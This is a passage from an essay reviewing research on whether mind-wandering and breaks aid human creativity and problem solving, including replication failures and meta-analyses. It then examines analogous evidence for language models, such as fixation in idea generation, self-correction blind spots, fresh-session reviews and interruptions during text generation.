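In the second study, the easy task more than tripled the rate of mind-wandering but did not change the quality of the ideas. People whose minds wandered more during that task did not have better ideas either. The results were the same when Murray and colleagues left out thoughts about the creativity test, and when a program scored the answers by how remote they were from the object, though in the second study the program's scores agreed poorly with the human raters' scores.

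A study can fail to find an effect because it was too small. With groups of 36, an effect has to be about d = 0.6 or larger to be as statistically clear as Baird's result. In Murray's first study, the confidence interval for the advantage of the easy task ran from −0.17 to 0.41. For the second, the averages in the table imply an interval from about −0.30 to 0.19. Both intervals exclude an effect as large as 0.6 but leave room for a small benefit.

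The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Murray and colleagues recruited people online rather than students in a laboratory, told them in advance that a creativity test would follow, and rated the quality of ideas, whereas Baird counted rare ones. Murray's study had no group that rested or continued without a break, so it could not test whether a break itself helps. But a benefit that disappears under such changes would be of little use at work, where conditions vary far more.

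Murray and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using Baird's result to support theories of mind-wandering. That seems right. Other scientists had cited Baird's result 914 times by April 2021, and more than half of those citations came after Smeekens and Kane published their results.

### Evidence that still favours daydreaming

The remaining support comes mostly from correlations. Baird and colleagues also found that people who described themselves as frequent daydreamers had rare ideas somewhat more often (r = 0.22 for the repeated objects and 0.20 for the new ones). Smeekens and Kane found a weak link between creativity and a daydreaming questionnaire, even though their probes showed none. Yamaoka and Yukawa (2020), in *Mind wandering in creative problem-solving*, found a small link between mind-wandering and divergent thinking, but caution that intelligence or working memory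 could explain it. They also cite a study that linked deliberate mind-wandering to more creative achievement and spontaneous mind-wandering to less, although popular accounts credit the spontaneous kind with good ideas.

Researchers studying reading detect harm from mind-wandering when they interrupt people to ask whether their minds have wandered, but almost none when they ask people to describe their habits. The link with creativity, by contrast, is easier to find when people describe their habits. One possible reason is that people who think of themselves as imaginative also think of themselves as daydreamers, regardless of how much their minds wander during a particular task.

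Some studies did measure thoughts during the break and still found a link. Leszczynski and colleagues used puzzles with a single answer. A person sees three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and looks for a word that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". People whose minds wandered more during a monotonous task solved more puzzles afterwards. Murray and colleagues point out that the analysis did not separate thoughts about the puzzles from other stray thoughts, so some participants may have done better because they had kept working on the puzzles during the task.

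Writing is closer to what creative people actually do. *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025) is a preregistered study, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance. It compared different kinds of break from a writing task and found that the more people's minds wandered during the break, the more their creative performance improved. This is the most favourable recent result, and preregistration makes it less likely that the researchers picked it out of many analyses. But researchers can assign people only to a type of break, not to an amount of mind-wandering, so the wandering may not have caused the improvement. Writers who were pleased with their story and confident about the next part may have felt freer to let their thoughts drift.

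Rodriguez-Boerwinkle, Welhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Divergent Thinking, Executive-Control Abilities, and Mind-Wandering*, found no significant link between mind-wandering in the laboratory and overall creativity, but they did find one with scores based on people's most creative answers. An average can hide such a link because a person who gives one brilliant answer and five dull ones gets a low average. In an exploratory analysis, people with higher scores for their most creative answers also tended to have more fantastical, unrealistic daydreams. Both results are correlations across people, and the second needs a new study designed to test it.

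The kind of mind-wandering may therefore matter more than the amount. Standard probes count any thought unrelated to the task, whether someone is going over an argument with their partner for ten minutes or moving from the rain to a holiday to the design of umbrellas. Only the second person's thoughts move freely, and they seem more likely to bring distant ideas together. Murray and colleagues think this may explain their null result, and recommend that researchers ask how freely thoughts are moving instead of whether they concern the task.

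Teng and Lien (2022), in *Propensity or diversity?*, similarly propose that the variety of stray thoughts matters more than their number. They compared a 0-back task with a focused-breathing exercise, which they expected to produce fewer but more varied stray thoughts. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* separates mind-wandering that people notice from mind-wandering they don't. *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* distinguishes constructive daydreams, which are playful or full of plans, from unhappy ones and from poor attention. It describes the overall evidence as "mixed".

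These distinctions are plausible, but they let the theory's defenders explain away any failure by saying that the mind-wandering was the wrong kind. To test the theory convincingly, researchers would have to define the useful kind in advance, find a break that produces more of it, and show that people who take that break have better ideas than people who take another break that is just as long and pleasant. Until someone has shown this, evidence for programs that imitate daydreaming, such as the one proposed in *LLM Daydreaming*, will have to come from testing the programs themselves.

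### Ideas away from the desk

The best evidence from daily life comes from a diary study, *When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019). Schooler had also worked on Baird's experiment. The participants were theoretical physicists and professional writers, 98 in a first study for two weeks and 87 in a second for one week. Every evening, they described their most important creative idea of the day, if they'd had one, and reported what they had been doing and thinking when it came.

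The researchers attributed an idea to mind-wandering only if the person had been doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. About one idea in five qualified in both studies. Participants rated these ideas no more or less creative or important than the others, both on the day and three or six months later, when the researchers sent them their own descriptions of the ideas.

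Ideas from idle moments did feel like sudden insights more often, and they more often concerned problems on which the person had been stuck. In the first study, 26 per cent of the ideas that got someone unstuck came during mind-wandering, compared with 14 per cent of the ideas on projects that were going steadily. In the second, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent.

Four out of five ideas in this study came while participants were working or thinking about the problem, though people often read it as proof that good ideas come in the shower. The remaining fifth also has to be compared with how much time people spend on other things. Suppose a writer is awake for 16 hours and spends six of them neither working nor thinking about the script. If those six hours produce 20 per cent of the ideas, that is 3.3 per cent an hour. The other ten hours produce 80 per cent, or 8 per cent an hour. On these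 assumptions, an idle hour yields less than half as many ideas as one of the others. Gable and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that it is notable that mind-wandering produces such ideas at all, even if it is less efficient than work.

Memory could also make mind-wandering seem more useful for creativity than it is. A solution that came to someone at a bus stop makes a good story, so they will probably still remember it that evening, while a small improvement made in the middle of other work is easier to forget. Sudden insights can also seem better than they are. Participants at first rated ideas that had felt like sudden insights as more important than their other ideas, but those ratings later fell more.

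Even a perfect record would not show what caused an idea. The physicist at the bus stop may have found the solution because of a morning's work on the equations, and might have found it just as soon at the desk. The link with impasses also has an ordinary explanation. People who are stuck tend to put a problem away, so the solution has fewer chances to come while they are working on it. To find out whether idleness helps, researchers would have to give some stuck people an idle hour and others an hour spent differently, then compare how many in each group solve the problem.

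### Does a wandering mind catch mistakes?

When someone is checking work, mind-wandering mainly causes errors. To notice a mistake, a person has to compare what is in front of them with what should be there, and a proofreader who is thinking about dinner takes in less of the page. The lapse is also hard to correct because people usually don't notice it at first.

Mind-wandering might still help afterwards. Stray thoughts often return to unfinished business, as when someone remembers on the way home that they forgot to attach a file. Steindorf's thesis, *The Nature of the Wandering Mind*, describes an experiment that resembles this situation. Participants learned a shopping list and recalled half of it. The researchers told one group that they would need the other half later and let the other group believe that the memory test was over. Everyone then worked on a task with letters, during which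 the researchers asked them ten times what they were thinking about.

The two groups' minds wandered equally often, and they did the letter task equally well. But people who expected to need the list thought about it more and later remembered more of it. The experiment changed what people expected but not how much their minds wandered, so it does not show that more wandering improves memory. It does suggest that people can use the wandering they do anyway to keep an unfinished task in mind.

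Stray thoughts about a problem did not help people solve it, however. In three further experiments, participants read about the good and bad features of several apartments, then did another task before judging which were best. An easy task led to more stray thoughts about the apartments than a hard one, but people who had more of these thoughts judged no better, and if anything slightly worse.

None of these experiments tested whether people are more likely to notice a mistake in a piece of work if their minds wander after finishing it. If so, the benefit probably comes from being reminded that something is unfinished. An agent can get such a reminder without being distracted from its current step if the surrounding program shows it a list of open tasks and unchecked assumptions at set points.

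## Setting a problem aside and coming back to it

A break could help people solve problems even if mind-wandering during the break doesn't help. Psychologists have compared breaks with continuous work since 1938, and in most of their experiments, people did better with a break.

### How an incubation experiment works

In the Remote Associates Test, people look for one word that goes with three others, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Someone may quickly think of "chocolate", which goes with "Swiss" and "cake" but not with "cottage". While "chocolate" keeps coming to mind, the answer, "cheese", is hard to think of. Psychologists use the term "fixation" for being stuck on an early idea or a wrong approach that blocks better ones.

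An experiment could give everyone a minute to work on this puzzle, then randomly divide those who haven't solved it into two groups. One group does sums for five minutes before returning to the puzzle for another minute, while the control group goes straight on. Both groups get two minutes on the puzzle in total, and the researchers compare how many people in each group solve it in the second minute.

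To test whether setting a problem aside helps, an experiment has to compare people who spent equal time working on it. In the earliest experiment, in 1938, a researcher named Patrick asked people to propose ways of studying how heredity and environment affect human beings. One group answered on the spot, while the other took a diary home and returned two to three weeks later with proposals that scientists rated more highly. But nobody had told the diary group to stop thinking about the problem, so they may have worked on it for longer.

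*A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, by Dodds, Ward and Smith, covers 39 experiments. Taking a break from the problem helped in 26 of them, made no difference in 10 and helped only certain people in 3. In one experiment where a break didn't help, chess players worked on a difficult position. Half of those who took a two-hour break solved it, and so did half of those who worked straight through.

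The largest success used a puzzle about four chains of three links each. The owner wants to join them into one closed loop for 15 cents, and opening a link costs 2 cents while closing one costs 3. The solution is to open all three links of one chain and use them to join the other three chains. The obvious method, opening one link of each chain and using it to connect the next, costs 20 cents.

In a first experiment, 61 per cent of people who took a break solved the chain puzzle, compared with 47 per cent of those who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance. People did better if the break came after 13 minutes of work than if it came after 3, so in a second experiment the researcher, Silveira, gave everyone in the break group three and a half hours off after 13 minutes. This time 81 per cent of them solved the puzzle, compared with 38 per cent of the control group. But a break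 that long also gives people plenty of time to think about the puzzle without the researcher knowing, so many researchers use shorter breaks and fill them with another task.

### What the meta-analyses found

Sio and Ormerod's *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) pooled 117 studies and found that breaks help people solve problems. The average effect was d = 0.29, according to *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*.

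The benefit of a break was larger for divergent thinking, at about 0.65, than for insight problems that involve words or pictures. It also grew with the time people had spent on the problem before the break, as in the chain experiments. Demanding tasks during the break reduced the benefit, but for word puzzles, an easy task worked better than rest.

*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled 195 effect sizes from 52 studies of creative tasks and found an average benefit of d = 0.393, with a confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533. At that average, someone who took a break has a 61 per cent chance of outscoring someone who did not. Both analyses show a small benefit from taking a break, but only Liu and colleagues found that the benefit was similar whatever the mental load of the break task.

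This disagreement affects the common advice to do something light, such as washing up, when stuck on a problem. Both analyses compare studies that differ in many ways besides the break task, so neither can settle it. The results of experiments that change only the break task also conflict. In Baird's experiment, an easy digit task led to better ideas than a harder one or rest, but in Murray's larger studies the easy and hard tasks led to equally good ideas.

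In *Some Effects of Sex and Culture on Creativity, No Effect of Incubation*, Kazemian, Borhani and colleagues tested 64 people after each of four breaks, in which they copied a simple painting, copied a complex one, did the easy digit task or rested. None of the breaks improved their ideas more than the others. Since every condition included a break, the experiment cannot show whether taking a break is better than carrying on.

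Mood may matter more than difficulty. In *Verbal divergent thinking facilitated by a pleasurable incubation interval* (2015), participants spent the break watching videos meant to produce different emotions. Whatever the emotion, their ideas were more original after a break than after continuous work, and they were most original after the pleasant videos.

### How much of the benefit is publication bias?

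Neither meta-analysis's abstract gives an estimate corrected for publication bias. Many experiments in this field are small, so the true benefit could be smaller than either average.

Research on creativity training suggests how much smaller the benefit of incubation might be after correcting for publication bias. Sio later criticised earlier meta-analyses of such training for overlooking this bias. In the new analysis, *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, the average benefit was g = 0.53 before correction and between 0.29 and 0.32 afterwards. Half of the studies had 53 participants or fewer. If incubation studies were biased to the same degree, their average benefit would fall from 0.393 to between 0.22 and 0.24, and a single experiment would need hundreds of participants to detect it reliably.

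### Three explanations

People might do better after a break because they forget a wrong idea, because they come across a hint, or because they keep working on the problem without being aware of it. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What happens during the break | When a break should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A wrong idea fades from memory | When people have become stuck on a wrong idea |
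| Chance cues | A person comes across something that suggests the answer | When the surroundings contain a useful hint |
| Unconscious work | The search for an answer continues outside awareness | When the break task leaves mental capacity free, even if nobody was stuck |

The theories also differ on how long a break should be, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *The incubation effect of creative thinking*. If people need to forget, a longer break should help more. If they rely on hints, a medium break should be best, presumably because they need time to come across a hint but may no longer connect it with the problem if they have been away too long. Another version of the fixation theory holds that people drop a false assumption as soon as their attention moves elsewhere, so a short break should work as well as a long one.

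### Evidence for forgetting

Recalling "chocolate" makes it easier to recall the next time, so trying harder can strengthen the block. If the person stops trying, "chocolate" gradually loses this advantage and "cheese" is more likely to come to mind.

The most direct test was a large online experiment with 12 problems, which were anagrams or three-word puzzles. The researchers fixed the working time for each problem and varied only whether people had that time all at once or split up by breaks. Breaks made no difference when the problems appeared on their own, but they helped when the researchers added misleading clues, much as "chocolate" would mislead someone working on the cheese puzzle.

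Rest and unconscious work don't easily explain this result, because either should also have helped people who had no misleading clues. The result is also a reason not to rely on the average effect, since a break may help someone stuck on a wrong idea a lot and do nothing for someone who just hasn't found the answer yet.

A break can also make people less likely to stick with a familiar method when a simpler one would work. Suppose a person has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and needs 100 litres. They can fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 litres and 3 litres twice. After several problems like this, they get jars of 23, 49 and 3 litres and need 20. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is simpler to fill the 23-litre jar and pour off 3. Dodds and colleagues describe a study by Kaplan in which some people did a word test between the problems that taught the old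 method and those with a shortcut. These people were less likely to keep using the old method than people who had no such break.

A further experiment compared people who differed in how well they could suppress competing memories. When people worked on puzzles without stopping, those with better suppression did better throughout, but when people took a break, those with better suppression had an advantage only before it. One explanation is that the wrong answers faded during the break, so there was less to suppress.

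Liu and colleagues compared studies with misleading, helpful and irrelevant cues and found that the type of cue made a difference. This might have settled the matter, but their account of the result is contradictory. They describe the effect with misleading cues as "stronger and more negative", which would normally mean that breaks made misled people do worse. Yet they interpret it as a sign that breaks encourage unconventional thinking, which would suggest that breaks helped. The finding therefore can't count as evidence for or against forgetting.

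Forgetting could also explain why breaks help divergent thinking, even though nobody gives participants a misleading clue. Someone who has listed "build a wall" and "build a barbecue" as uses for a brick may keep thinking of things to build. In another of Kaplan's experiments, people listed consequences of an imaginary event, such as everyone losing the ability to read. Those who had a 30-minute break after two minutes of work produced as many ideas in the two minutes after the break as in the two minutes before it, while those who worked straight through produced fewer in their second two minutes. This result is consistent with forgetting but does not rule out other explanations.

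### Evidence for chance cues

A person stuck on the cheese puzzle may see a cheese sandwich at lunch. According to the cue explanation, the failed attempt leaves the problem active in memory, so the person notices a connection they would otherwise have missed.

In one experiment, people tried a problem and then read a story about a similar problem with a similar solution. They did better than people who spent time away from the problem without reading the story, but no better than people who read the story before seeing the problem. The story was a useful hint, but having already tried the problem did not make people better at using it, contrary to what the cue explanation predicts.

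Chance cues can't explain most of the laboratory results either, because a break task such as doing sums offers no obvious hints for a problem such as thinking of uses for a brick. Cues probably matter more in daily life, where a break may last for days and include conversations and reading. How much they help then depends on what a person happens to come across, and someone who deliberately looks for relevant material may find more of it.

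### Evidence for unconscious work

The theory that people solve problems unconsciously got much of its support from experiments on decisions. In the standard version, participants read 12 facts about each of four cars, one of which has more good features than the others. One group then thinks about the choice for three minutes while another does a word-search puzzle. In some experiments, the puzzle group chose better, which the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues took as evidence that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought.

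Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, suspected that these results were due to chance. Each participant usually makes only one choice, and whether it is right depends on memory, concentration, interest in cars and much else. In a small experiment, one group can therefore easily do better even if the puzzle has no effect. Of the 17 experiments in an earlier review, only five found a clear advantage for distraction, and those five had the largest effects and the smallest samples.

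Supporters of the theory explained the mixed results differently. Their meta-analysis found an average advantage of 0.218 and suggested that distraction helps only under certain conditions, such as when the facts appear briefly and the distracting task is a word-search puzzle. Nieuwenstein and colleagues therefore met all of these conditions in a replication with 399 students. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, making one choice after thinking it over and the other after a word search.

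The students picked the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking and 61.9 per cent of the time after the word search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because each person in earlier experiments made only one choice, the researchers also looked at first choices alone, which were right 55.6 per cent of the time after thinking and 55.2 per cent after the word search. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, with 322 participants in all, the figures had been 31 and 62 per cent.

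The researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 7.83 times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the kind of effect its supporters had reported. A meta-analysis of 61 experiments, including this one, then showed only small studies had found a clear advantage.

The students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. The experiment therefore shows that neither careful thought nor distraction added much once people had read the facts, not that careful thought is better.

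### What the decision experiments mean for incubation

This failure isn't evidence against incubation in general. In the car experiment, the distraction comes straight after the facts, before people have tried to decide. If breaks work by helping people forget a wrong approach, a break should not help here, because they don't have one yet. They also choose among options they have already seen, whereas someone stuck on a puzzle has to come up with the answer. Nieuwenstein and colleagues found 13 comparisons on creativity, but left them out of their meta-analysis because the tasks were too different.

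The failure weakens the case for unconscious work, because it removes the best-known evidence that people can process complicated information while they think about something else. The remaining evidence is mostly indirect. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* describes experiments in which people had better ideas if they did another task immediately after reading the instructions. Forgetting cannot easily explain this result, because these people had not started on the problem. But the 13 creativity comparisons came from only five papers, and the decision experiments show that a few small studies can mislead.

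Supporters also point to the kind of break that works best. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* cites an experiment in which the most helpful break task required attention but left some mental capacity free, and suggests that people used the spare capacity to restructure the problem. Forgetting could also explain this result, because an easy task keeps people from rehearsing the wrong idea, as they might while resting. But Liu and colleagues found that the mental load of the task made no difference, and if that is right, there is no such pattern to explain.

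Even Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014) concede, in *Creativity—the unconscious foundations of the incubation period*, that the factors known to strengthen or weaken incubation's effect do not show whether it depends on unconscious work or on relaxation, forgetting or a change of approach.

### Switching to another task instead of resting

If a break works by getting people away from a wrong idea, switching to other work might help as much as resting. In *On Repeat*, Kagan, Jost and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments with 638 people at a German university to test whether people do better when they alternate between two tasks than when they finish one before starting the other.

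In a version of Scrabble, participants had 12 minutes to fill two boards, one with nouns and one with verbs. They had 100 letters for each board and earned five points for every letter they used. Their pay depended on the lower of the two scores. One group spent six minutes on each board in turn. The other groups could switch whenever they liked, under different restrictions:

| Way of working | Average of the lower score |
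|---|---|
| One board, then the other | 174 |
| Switching, with equal time for each board and no changes to words from the first half | 194 |
| Switching, with no changes to words from the first half | 202 |
| Switching freely | 203 |

The improvements are roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the effect of a break in the meta-analyses. The group with equal time for each board provides the fairest comparison, because its members had the same six minutes per board as the people who did not switch, but in shorter stretches. People who had to stay on one board slowed down sharply towards the end of the six minutes, especially on their first board, which suggests they were running out of ideas.

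That comparison is the fairest but also the least certain. Its 20-point difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). After Kagan and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, familiarity with Scrabble and other factors, the difference grew to 46 points and became statistically significant. In randomized experiments, such adjustments usually change the result much less, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

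In a further experiment, participants did not have to think of words. They received 20 five-letter words for each board and had to fit as many as possible into a small grid. People who could switch scored 97 points on average, compared with 81 for those who could not, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those who could switch also removed words from the grid more often, 3.5 times against 2.3. On such a small grid, people can usually improve only by removing words they have already placed, so the switchers seem to have been more willing to give up a poor arrangement. But some of their advantage may have come from spending more time on the weaker board, since only the lower score counted. This experiment had no group with equal time for each board to check this.

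In another task, participants looked for the best combination of features for a lemonade stand. Switching led them to explore more widely, which helped when the best choice for one feature depended on the others. When improving one feature at a time was enough to reach the best combination, people who did not switch did just as well.

Kagan and colleagues liken switching to incubation because switching takes people away from a problem for a while. An earlier experiment by Kaplan supports the comparison. Participants spent 10 minutes on each of five problems, one of which asked for consequences of an imaginary event. People who worked on that problem in two sessions listed an average of 20.4 ideas, compared with 15.7 for those who did it in one session.

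In many psychology experiments, though, people who switch between short, unrelated tasks become slower and make more mistakes. The two Scrabble boards were so similar that switching took little effort. The advantage of switching also shrank over time, and it was small when people did the easier board first or when the total score counted instead of the lower one. A programmer who has to recall a complicated design after every switch could easily lose more than they gain.

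### Does tiredness play a part?

The best-supported explanation for why breaks help is that they give people time away from a wrong idea. Recovery from tiredness might also help, but the experiments show little sign of this. A break can help after only two minutes on a puzzle, when people are hardly exhausted. For word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break worked better than resting, although rest should be the best kind of break for a tired person. And the people who alternated between Scrabble boards worked for the full 12 minutes without any rest.

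However, laboratory sessions are short. After six hours of hard work, a person might well benefit from recovery in addition to forgetting, and a night's sleep might help in other ways. These benefits would be reasons to rest, but they wouldn't show that getting tired improves thinking.

Tiredness could still be useful as a signal to take a break. People who feel no strain might stay on a hopeless approach for hours, whereas tired people stop and so get a chance to forget it. But the signal is poorly timed, because a person can get stuck long before they feel tired, or feel tired just as the work is going well. It would make more sense to take a break after several attempts that all follow the same idea. Even a well-timed break would not be enough for an AI agent, because a wrong idea in its context does not fade while it waits.

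## Fresh contexts and interruptions in language models

A language model computes nothing during a pause, so the three explanations for human incubation make different predictions for it. If breaks help people through unconscious thought, a model should gain nothing from waiting. If breaks help people forget wrong ideas, waiting still should not help a model, but deleting the wrong idea from its context should. If breaks help by exposing people to chance hints, adding new text to the model's context should help.

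Waiting could help if the model computed during the pause. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes models with a "sleep" phase, in which they stop at intervals to make several more passes over the text they have already read before continuing. This extra computation helped them make better use of that text than models without the phase, and longer phases helped more.

### Do models get stuck on early ideas?

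Removing the history can help only if something in it holds the model back. To test for fixation, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions to each give ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. Each person and session had access to their own earlier ideas. A model then sorted every idea by field (such as strength or recovery), need (such as fun or convenience) and form (such as an app or clothing), using 28 categories in all.

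The first idea always covers three categories, and each later one can add up to three more. On average, people added 1.020 new categories per idea and GPT-4o added 1.023. If every idea fell into its categories at random, the average would be about 1.75, because later ideas would repeat some categories by chance. People and models both fell well short of that, but this alone does not prove that early ideas held them back, because some kinds of product may come to mind more often than others.

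Changing the procedure gives better evidence. Some GPT-4o sessions first listed ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from one another before writing them out in full. Their rate rose to 1.35 new categories per idea, while people who followed a similar procedure stayed at about 1.04. The conditions ranked in the same order when Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model that keeps producing one kind of idea may need only an instruction to vary its ideas, whereas people seem to find such an instruction hard to follow.

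Models also favour familiar ideas because of their training. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B) 81 short design problems, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online, and tried 25 prompts. The models kept returning to familiar solutions, most of them digital. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas generally increased novelty more than elaborate prompts based on established creativity methods. But the study used software to measure novelty as distance from the ideas that plain prompts produced, so an absurd and useless idea could score well.

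Even with the best prompts, models from different companies still produced very similar ideas. A fresh session removes the influence of earlier text but doesn't change the tendencies stored in a model's weights.

### Errors that models miss in their own work

Fixation could also make it harder to notice mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually correct it. If the same statement appears as the beginning of the model's own answer, the model may simply stop there. Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

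blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of cases when the error is the user's, but in only 28 per cent when the error is its own, would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent for the 14 open models in the main test, none of which wrote out their reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. Models trained to reason had small blind spots, and some did better with their own errors than with the user's.

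The models could correct the same errors in a user's message, so they had the necessary knowledge. Tsui traces the problem to training. Ordinary training examples contain hardly any words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent.

A model that checks its work as if someone else had written it can catch some real mistakes, but probably not most of them. These results came from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have been unable to recognise many of the others.

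A long context can also lead models to reason more briefly and check their own work less often, according to *Reasoning Shift* (2026). Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that models had produced after a long input improved their answers, and it helped more when the long input had been removed. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), prompting models to reconsider at moments when they were uncertain also made them more accurate.

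### Does a fresh session find more mistakes?

If the history makes a model overlook mistakes, a reviewer without that history should find more of them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with ten computer programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. One program for counting business days, for example, counted Saturdays as working days.

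The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions. It saw the full session history, the full history plus a first review, only the original request and the finished work, or only the finished work. In the last two conditions, it started a fresh session.

Song scored the reviews by precision (the share of reported faults that matched a planted error), by recall (the share of planted errors found) and by F1, which combines them:

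F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Original request and finished work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Full history and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004). Its small lead over a single review in the old session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

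Even the advantage over a second review is less secure than its p-value suggests. Song ran the experiment three times, and almost the whole advantage comes from the first run, in which the F1 scores were 37.2 per cent for the fresh session and 18.7 per cent for the second review. The scores were 25.0 and 22.5 per cent in the second run, and 23.7 and 23.9 per cent in the third. The old sessions also produced reviews in Korean and the fresh ones in English, but the scoring program compared the wording of both with a Korean list of errors, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

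Another problem is that Song could not confirm that the results from the third run of the single review were the model's unedited output, and so excluded them. If that run had been included, the fresh session would have appeared reliably better than a single review as well.

A developer who wants a second review still risks little by starting a new session, which uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. But every kind of review missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors, so a fresh session does not replace tests.

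### Is a fresh session a form of incubation?

Song calls comparing a fresh session with incubation a "category error". A new session has no memory of the old one, whether a second or a year has passed, so the model has received different input rather than taken a break. Song adds that if incubation were at work, a delay within the same session should help, and argues that the second review in the old session counts against incubation because it brought no improvement.

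That condition had no delay, so it cannot test a delay's effect. Song is still right that neither rest nor unconscious work can explain what a fresh session does.

But rest and unconscious work are only two of the possible reasons breaks help people. The best-supported explanation is that a break helps people let go of a wrong idea. If that is right, breaks have something in common with fresh sessions, which do the same for a language model more thoroughly.

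A fresh session, however, loses everything that nobody copies into it, including useful findings, while someone who returns to a puzzle after lunch has forgotten some of the wrong approach but still knows the puzzle and much of what they tried. Another difference is that Song's reviewers looked for faults in finished work, whereas incubation concerns unsolved problems. The closest human equivalent is a colleague who reads a report for the first time. To test the comparison with incubation directly, researchers would have to let agents get stuck on a problem, then compare those that carry on with those that restart from a short description of it, giving both the same number of further attempts.

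### Interrupting a model with a new subject

Interruptions can also show whether new text helps more than a pause. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each run began with one sentence, such as one about a town with two clocks, and continued for 4,500 tokens, and the model could not stop early. Without interruptions, the model soon began to repeat itself, in one case repeating "Highly recommended" for 2,000 tokens.

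A penalty on recently used words stopped the worst repetition. Claude Opus 5 rated how surprising short passages were on a scale from 0 to 10, and the penalty raised the average from 0.45 to 1.60. In some runs, the program also inserted a change of subject every 150 or 300 tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," and the model continued as if it had written the words itself. These interruptions raised the average by 1.2 to 1.4 points, to about 3. The size of the gain depended on the interval and on whether the average included passages the model had copied from its own earlier text.

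To find out which part of the interruption mattered, Ono Filho inserted either a bare paragraph break or a new subject every 300 tokens, and either kept the earlier text in the context or dropped everything except the opening sentence. These are the average ratings for surprise:

| What the program inserted | Earlier text kept | Earlier text dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph break | 1.47 | 2.07 |
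| New subject | 2.90 | 3.75 |

A paragraph break, the closest thing to a pause in this experiment, did not help when the earlier text was kept. Introducing a new subject helped most, much as a chance hint might help a person. Removing the earlier text added to the gain, as the forgetting explanation would predict, though partly because the model could no longer copy it. Reinserting the opening sentence or a piece of the model's own earlier text was no better than not interrupting.

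The experiment's first design was more elaborate and based on theories of human creativity. A monitor looked for promising moments to intervene, a judge assessed the ideas, and the system could return to earlier ones. On the main model, these parts gave no detectable improvement over interruptions at fixed intervals. In a later test, a judge could cancel an interruption when the latest passage was good, so that the model could develop it, but this did not help either. Any success of a program that imitates daydreaming may therefore come simply from regular changes of subject.

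### What the judge got wrong

In the first version of the study, the gains looked larger because the judging model rated the inserted sentences as if the base model had written them. Ono Filho then rated only text that the base model had written.

The interruptions also led the model to copy itself. The program used four sentences in rotation, and when one came round again, the model often repeated what it had written after it the last time. With an interruption every 150 or 300 tokens, 65 to 80 per cent of the rated passages were mostly copies. The judge was given only the 600 tokens before each passage, so it often missed the original and credited the copy with surprise and with connecting distant ideas. Without the copies, the gain in surprise at the 150-token interval fell only from 1.42 to 1.19 points, but the gain in connection fell from 2.37 to 0.71.

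The more surprising passages also did not make a better text overall. When the judge read the whole output with the inserted sentences removed, it scored texts interrupted every 150 tokens 0.10 for surprise and uninterrupted texts 1.40. The interrupted texts read as a series of restarts. Three human readers rated passages from the first version of the study and found the interrupted ones more surprising but somewhat less coherent.

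Ono Filho then used a task where a program could measure success. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the aim is to fit them into as few bins as possible. The model wrote short programs to choose a bin for each item. In some runs, it received a comment every 300 tokens suggesting a new angle. There were 15 different comments, to keep the model from learning a cycle.

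The interrupted runs produced an average of 9.2 working programs, compared with 2.0 in the uninterrupted runs. Many were duplicates, but the number of distinct working programs also rose, from 1.8 to 5.1. Ono Filho describes this as a three- to fourfold increase. However, the best program in each interrupted run was no better than in the uninterrupted runs. Hardly any run beat "best fit", a well-known rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

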